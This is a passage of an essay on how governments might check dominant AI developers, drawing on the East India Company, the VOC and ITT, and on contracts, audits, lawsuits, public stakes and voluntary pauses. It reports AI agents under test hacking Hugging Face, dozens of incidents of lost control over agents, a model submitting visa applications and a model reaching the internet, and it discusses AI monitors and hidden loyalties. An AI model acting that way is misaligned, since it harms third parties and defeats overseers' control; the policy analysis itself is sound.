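Marcuzzi and Terzi propose five measures for governments that depend on SpaceX: conditions in government contracts, a second supplier, a government representative on the board, a minority public stake, and joint purchasing by allies. All five could in principle apply to AI. Marcuzzi and Terzi looked for measures that would make a government less dependent on its leading firm without making the firm less competitive, because they doubt that a government racing a foreign rival would accept anything else. They are probably right, but this requirement rules out much of what worked on the East India Company, such as taking away its trade.

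### Privileges that run out

Parliament ended the Company's monopolies when the Company had to ask for its charter to be renewed. American AI developers have no similar licence to renew, because the executive order of June 2026 did not create one.

The FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. A suspension is harder to use than an expiry date, because an official has to confront the company and show that the danger is imminent. When a licence expires, the company has to justify renewing it.

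Marcuzzi and Terzi see government contracts as the modern version of charter renewal. They propose that governments insist on terms that protect competition, give the government access to data and keep different firms' systems compatible. This approach suits SpaceX, since much of the space business would be unprofitable without public customers, but governments have less leverage over AI developers, which have plenty of other customers. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

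The Pentagon has already used its contracts as leverage to press a developer for fewer restrictions on its model. A buyer can use this leverage to remove safety conditions from a contract as well as to add them.

### A supervisor inside the firm

The Act of 1773 put Parliament's nominees on the Company's council in Calcutta, and the Act of 1784 gave ministers the final say over how the Company ruled. Ministers gained a good deal of control, but the Company continued to conquer territory.

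The nearest thing for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the terms. Each company promised to:

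1. monitor its models for dangerous abilities, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
4. have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

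The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor had examined a model.

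The Dutch East India Company's charter required a public audit every ten years. When the first fell due in 1612, the directors persuaded the States General to excuse them from it.

The Accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it sets no qualifications and no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a developer's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to examine very little, and customers might mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from rules that kept out less qualified competitors.

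The developer appoints the Accord's internal team, auditor and board committee, whereas the Company did not appoint the Board of Control of 1784. All three look more like the supervisors the Company chose for itself before the Regulating Act.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, deals with the companies over the Accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The force then told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic may take this warning seriously, but the Accord gives the force no power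 to fine them.

Marcuzzi and Terzi would go further and put a government representative on the board. Their precedent is the governor-general whom the Regulating Act created. That precedent is discouraging because Hastings, the first to hold the post, spent years quarrelling with Parliament's nominees. A single public director could also lose every vote. The main benefit would be that the director could learn about a model months before the company offered it to government testers, but this would depend on whether the director could pass on what the board had discussed in confidence.

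### Second suppliers

Competition has worked better than any other check so far. Opening the India trade to other merchants ended the Company's hold on it, and an American antitrust suit eventually separated United Fruit from its railway. AI developers already have close rivals, and the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude with rivals' models.

Competition between AI developers may not last if one pulls ahead. Marcuzzi and Terzi want governments to require a second supplier before they become too dependent on the first, but this can be hard to achieve. By their own figures, SpaceX launched 94 percent of the mass the United States sent to orbit in 2025, even though NASA had deliberately supported other launch companies. A second supplier is useful only if it keeps up with the first, which for AI could mean paying for a runner-up's computing power for years.

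Joint purchasing by allies, the fifth measure, would matter most to countries without a frontier developer. Several of them together could keep an alternative supplier in business, which none could afford alone. Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that allies currently trust each other enough to do this. The alternative would probably also lag behind the American models, so until its customers needed it, they would be paying more for a worse product.

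### Leaks and hearings

A leak revealed ITT's campaign in Chile and led to Senate hearings, though the senators missed the payments to Allende's opponents. The press has played a similar role with AI. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. METR has also testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

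ITT's chief lawyer tried to transfer a young colleague who had seen incriminating documents. California's AI law now forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so a lawyer who happened to see incriminating documents might have to rely on more general laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

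Lawsuits reached the older firms, but slowly. The Armenian merchants' case took eight years, and a jury ruled against Chiquita twenty years after its payments in Colombia ended. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, only four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages.

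California relies on two fairly general laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights shared by a whole community. A federal law that overrode state AI rules might therefore not block the case, depending on its wording. Bonta wants the court to stop the practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

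Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the complaint's most damaging figures. OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

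OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it would hardly notice a penalty this small. The court could impose a much larger one by counting every misleading statement to every customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty.

These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers. But a judge can order a company to hand over documents, a power that the Accord's auditors lack.

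Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mostly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. The claims include negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it was careful. That would give developers a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator had thought of, as long as the victims could show what caused the harm.

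### Part-ownership and takeover

The Crown's takeover in 1858 ended company rule in India but brought Indians little benefit. An AI developer would be harder to take over because its researchers could leave.

Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest a smaller step, in which the government holds a minority stake with some strategic rights but leaves the managers in charge. They point to the kings of France and Portugal, who owned shares in their countries' trading companies. Royal interference put French investors off, which is presumably why Marcuzzi and Terzi want the stake to be small. The US government has already bought part of the chipmaker Intel.

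At the valuation OpenAI was seeking, a government stake of a tenth of the company would cost about $140 billion. The government might pay with something other than cash, as it did with Intel, where grants it had already promised covered most of the price.

Owning part of a company can weaken a government's incentive to supervise it strictly. The East India Company's payments after 1767 gave the British government a reason to want high taxes in Bengal. Similarly, if the Treasury owned a tenth of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever a regulator delayed one of OpenAI's models.

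### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra worries that a company could get so far ahead that no second supplier could replace it. Her first proposal is to require developers to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. A company could then no longer keep a far better model for itself while its competitors and the army used older ones.

One obvious problem with Cotra's rule is that some models are dangerous to sell. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, but under the rule anyone could buy whatever OpenAI's own staff were using. The rule might still help, because a developer that thought a model too dangerous to sell would also have to stop using it. Governments could also limit sales to approved buyers, but someone would have to decide whom to approve.

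Access to a model is also worth less without the computers to run it. A developer with its own data centres could run a million copies while a ministry could afford only a thousand. The developer could also charge a price that almost nobody would pay. The rule would therefore have to cover price and computing power, making it much more complicated than it sounds.

Cotra's second proposal is that developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. The oath that the VOC's governors and soldiers swore to the States General had a similar purpose, but the VOC still worked against Dutch diplomacy.

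A model might keep such an oath better than a governor did if developers knew how to train it to do so reliably, but an inspector might miss a hidden loyalty in the model. The law can also fail to cover important matters, as Amodei argued about mass surveillance, and a model that only obeyed the law might have helped with it. A developer that sells abroad would have to decide which country's law its models should follow.

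Cotra accepts that a third party would need to verify compliance with both rules. The Accord's auditors might one day do this, but nobody has yet settled who is fit to be an auditor.

### Pauses that nobody can enforce

Developers have also slowed themselves down. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

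Both companies gave something up by pausing, which makes the pauses more convincing than a statement of concern. But each company chose when to start and could choose when to stop. A company that pauses alone also falls behind its rivals, and the administration has refused to support the antitrust exemption that would let companies pause together. Antitrust law, which protects customers from cartels, is therefore also making it harder for developers to be careful.

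Investors could make restraint harder. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected shareholders to interfere with those decisions. Private investors presumably want a return too, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

A public promise may be easier to enforce than a private intention. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. If that argument succeeds, a developer that announced a pause and secretly broke it could face a similar claim. An outside auditor could check for large training runs fairly easily, since they take so much computing power. But consumer law would not stop a developer from openly ending its pause.

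### When the government misuses a check

Any power to restrain a developer can also be used to make it do what the president wants. Linch thought nationalisation more likely than an all-powerful company, and envisaged an executive branch that controls what developers train their models to value and when they may release them. Such control would replace one dangerous concentration of power with another.

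The task force's membership already gives some grounds for concern. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic and tried to drive the company out of military work, and Anthropic now has to satisfy the body he helps lead. Another, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped to fund Leading the Future, so critics can reasonably ask whether the task force is too close to investors.

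Parliament faced this problem with Fox's India bill. Pitt's Act divided the power instead, giving ministers control of policy but leaving appointments to the directors. The arrangement was messy and left many abuses in place, but it kept a great many jobs out of ministers' hands.

The same approach would favour checks that work without the president's cooperation. Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's wider boycott of Anthropic, and state attorneys general can sue a developer whether or not the federal government approves. Attorneys general are politicians, and some will bring cases for publicity. But California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican one have both sued OpenAI, so the cases are hard to dismiss as the work of one party.

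The objection is strongest against nationalisation and against a licence that one official can withdraw at will. It is weaker against an auditor whose qualifications Congress has set, or a licence that a company can defend in court. These would be slower to use in an emergency, but Congress could allow a short emergency suspension that lapsed unless a judge extended it.

### Whether reform can wait for a crisis

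Marcuzzi and Terzi found that chartered companies were reformed only after visible damage. AI has so far followed the same pattern, but faster. The Accord came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, during what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, while Parliament passed the Regulating Act about three years after the Bengal famine. But the Act was compulsory, whereas the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the Accord's launch, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

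The attack served as a warning and did fairly little damage. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models or data. If most AI failures are visible and limited, governments can learn from them as they happen, and a law based on real incidents will probably be better than one based on guesses.

A policy of waiting works only if the first serious crisis is survivable. Britain could wait because the famine's victims were in Bengal and the Company never threatened Parliament's ability to pass laws. If Cotra is right about how quickly a leading developer could get ahead of its rivals, a government that waited might need that developer's help to enforce any law against it. A model could also do irreversible harm before anyone knew what it could do. Given how much models' hacking ability grew between April and December 2026, three years would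 be a long time to spend drafting a law.

Marcuzzi and Terzi also think rules are easier to agree on before a frontier becomes valuable. They cite the Antarctic Treaty, which has held since 1959 partly because nobody has found a way to make much money there. AI is well past that stage, with frontier developers seeking valuations above $1 trillion.

Congress could still act before it knows exactly what the risks are if it gave the law an expiry date. Legislators would then have to review the law, and the companies would have to argue again for what they wanted. The East India Company had to do this every twenty years, but two years would be more sensible for AI.
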